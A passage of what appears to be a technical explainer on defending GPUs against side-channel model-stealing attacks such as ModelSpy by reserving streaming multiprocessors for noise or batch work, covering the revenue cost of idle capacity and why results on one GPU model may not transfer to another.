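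Giving up idle capacity can also cost money, because batch jobs could use it. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) models data centres where batch jobs, which can wait, fill the GPU capacity that users leave idle. If users keep 10,000 GPUs busy 60% of the time, the idle time is equivalent to 4,000 GPUs. Selling it for batch work at only $1 per GPU-hour would bring in $35 million a year.

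The operator can replace the dummy work with a batch job that earns income, if an SM running the job is as noisy as one running random calculations. The job should be the operator's own, because a stranger's program on the same GPU could carry out a timing attack.

Finally, a test on one GPU model is weak evidence about another. ModelSpy lost much of its accuracy when Xiao and colleagues moved it to a card of a different generation, and a defence may not transfer any better. Reserving one of the eight SMs on a Jetson Orin Nano takes 12.5% of the chip, and that SM is never far from the target. Reserving 10% of an H100 takes 13 of its 132 SMs, but most of them may be too far from a probe to disturb its readings.

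Tests on one GPU can overstate or understate how well a reserve of capacity will protect another. A reserve that looks strong on a small board may fail in a server, and one that looks useless on a consumer card may work on a GPU whose radio signal is weaker. Operators should therefore test a reserve on the GPU model they use, with their own software and clock settings.
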